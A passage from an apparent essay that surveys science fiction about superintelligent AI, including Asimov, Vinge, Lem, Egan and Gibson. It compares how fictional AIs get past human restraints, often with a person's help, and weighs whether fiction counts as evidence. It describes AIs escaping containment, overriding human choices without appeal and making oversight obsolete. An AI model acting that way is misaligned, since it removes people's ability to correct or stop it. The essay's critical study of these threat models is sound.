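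Most of the stories take place some ten thousand years from now, when godlike AIs rule much of inhabited space. People have no practical way to restrain them, although higher minds can restrain one another. Some look after the humans in their territory, some ignore them, and a few are dangerous. Earlier in the setting's history, an AI called GAIA forces most people to leave Earth so that the planet can recover. GAIA may have good reasons, but the people it expels have no way to appeal its decision.

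This fictional world assumes that the scale of intelligence continues far above the human level and that each level has a decisive advantage over those below it. Neither assumption necessarily holds for real tiers of AI capability.

### A succession that ends well

In Isaac Asimov's *The Last Question* (1956), successive generations of computers improve for ten trillion years without turning against anyone. In 2061, two technicians ask a computer called Multivac whether people can ever reverse entropy, the process by which the universe runs down. It replies that it has too little data. Its successors, which serve first a planet, then a galaxy and then the universe, give the same reply to much the same question. After the last stars have died and human minds have merged with the final computer, it works out the answer and starts the universe again.

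In Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question", no human safeguard restrains the computers. Even Multivac, the earliest, has to adjust and correct itself because people could not do so quickly or well enough. Later computers design and build their own successors, which carry on their data and identity.

This is Asimov's solution to the problem that Salib thinks would make an AI hesitate. A machine has no reason to fear its successor if it expects to survive as part of that successor and keep the same aims. Asimov assumes that the machines preserve their aims through many redesigns, but he does not explain how. Researchers on self-improving agents have found it difficult to prove that aims would be preserved in this way.

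The story also makes it seem harmless that people no longer understand the machines. After the first few generations, nobody can check them or needs to. People in the story stay safe only because the machines' initial aim happened to be good and never changed. A reader who knew only this story could miss that and conclude that oversight was a temporary inconvenience.

### What defeats the restraint?

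| Work by | Does intelligence alone defeat the restraint? | Does a person open the way? | Attitude of the later generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sturgeon | No, the Neoterics never try | Yes, Kidder asks for the shield | Obedient to Kidder, unknown towards others |
| Egan | No, the Phites also need a laboratory | Yes, Daniel supplies it | Apparently indifferent |
| Lem | Largely | Partly, the builders let Golem develop itself | Golem is considerate, Honest Annie indifferent |
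| Gibson | No, Wintermute needs human help | Yes, several people | Mostly indifferent |
| Vinge | No, the Blight is dormant | Yes, researchers wake it | Hostile |
| Orion's Arm contributors | Largely | Sometimes | Kind, indifferent or hostile |
| Asimov | There is no restraint to defeat | Not needed | Kind |

In four of the seven works, a person lets the AI past its barriers, usually wanting something in return. Daniel wants a bigger computer, Vinge's researchers want the knowledge in the archive, and Case wants to save his own life. These plots support the premise that useful systems need some channel to the world more than the premise that a clever enough mind can defeat any barrier. Lem's work comes closest to supporting the second premise, but the builders in it deliberately made a machine that could change itself.

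Only the Blight's story depends mainly on hostility. An indifferent AI can also be very dangerous, as Honest Annie is to the people who disturb her. People have little control even in the kinder outcomes. In Asimov's universe, they depend on the machine's aims as completely as they would if it were hostile.

### Can a story count as evidence?

To write a good story, an author has to work through a sequence of events instead of stopping at "the AI escapes". Somebody has to own the machine, decide what it may access and have a reason to keep it running. Working out these details can reveal conditions that an abstract argument leaves out. *Crystal Nights*, for instance, separates the ability to stop an AI from the willingness to do so. A company could ask before an emergency who can halt its system and what they would lose by doing so. Forecasters also use this method. *AI 2027*, for example,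 presents a forecast as a story.

A story can also show that a general claim needs qualification. Vinge's Slow Zone, although fictional, is a consistent example of a fixed limit that greater intelligence does not help to overcome, which shows that being more intelligent is not the same as being able to escape.

A consistent story may still be extremely unlikely. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky warns against treating stories as observations. He complains that people often respond to the subject of advanced AI by mentioning *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as though those films recorded real events. Because writers choose the outcomes, a hundred films about robot rebellions provide no more evidence of a rebellion than a single film does.

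Yudkowsky also points out that people can be misled by a story they know is false. They may start from it and adjust too little, asking how the future will differ from the story when they had no reason to start there. Vivid details make this worse because they make a story more convincing, even though each one is another thing that has to be true. If a plot needs ten independent events and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening, the whole plot has about an 11 per cent chance.

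Writers also choose events for reasons unrelated to how likely they are. Vinge's Zones let him put characters with human-level minds in a galaxy with superhuman ones. Egan had come to think that anyone who evolved conscious beings in a computer would be morally bankrupt, because so many of them would suffer and die in the process. Daniel's punishment fits that view. Lem said that many of Golem's opinions were exaggerated versions of his own, but that he did not share its contempt for human emotion. He wanted readers to take its parting from humanity with tongue in cheek.

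Fiction is also biased by which stories people write and remember. A safeguard that works through fourteen generations of AI would make a dull novel, so fiction probably contains far more failures than a fair sample of possible futures would. Stories with happy endings are no better as evidence, since Asimov's kindly computers do not make a real AI any more likely to preserve good aims as it builds its successors.

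Yudkowsky's warning also applies to the pattern in the table. Novelists may have a person let the AI out because readers care about human choices, which would produce the same pattern even if real AIs needed no help. The 2026 incidents, in which people had left internet connections open, were not written to suit a plot, so they are much better evidence that human decisions matter.
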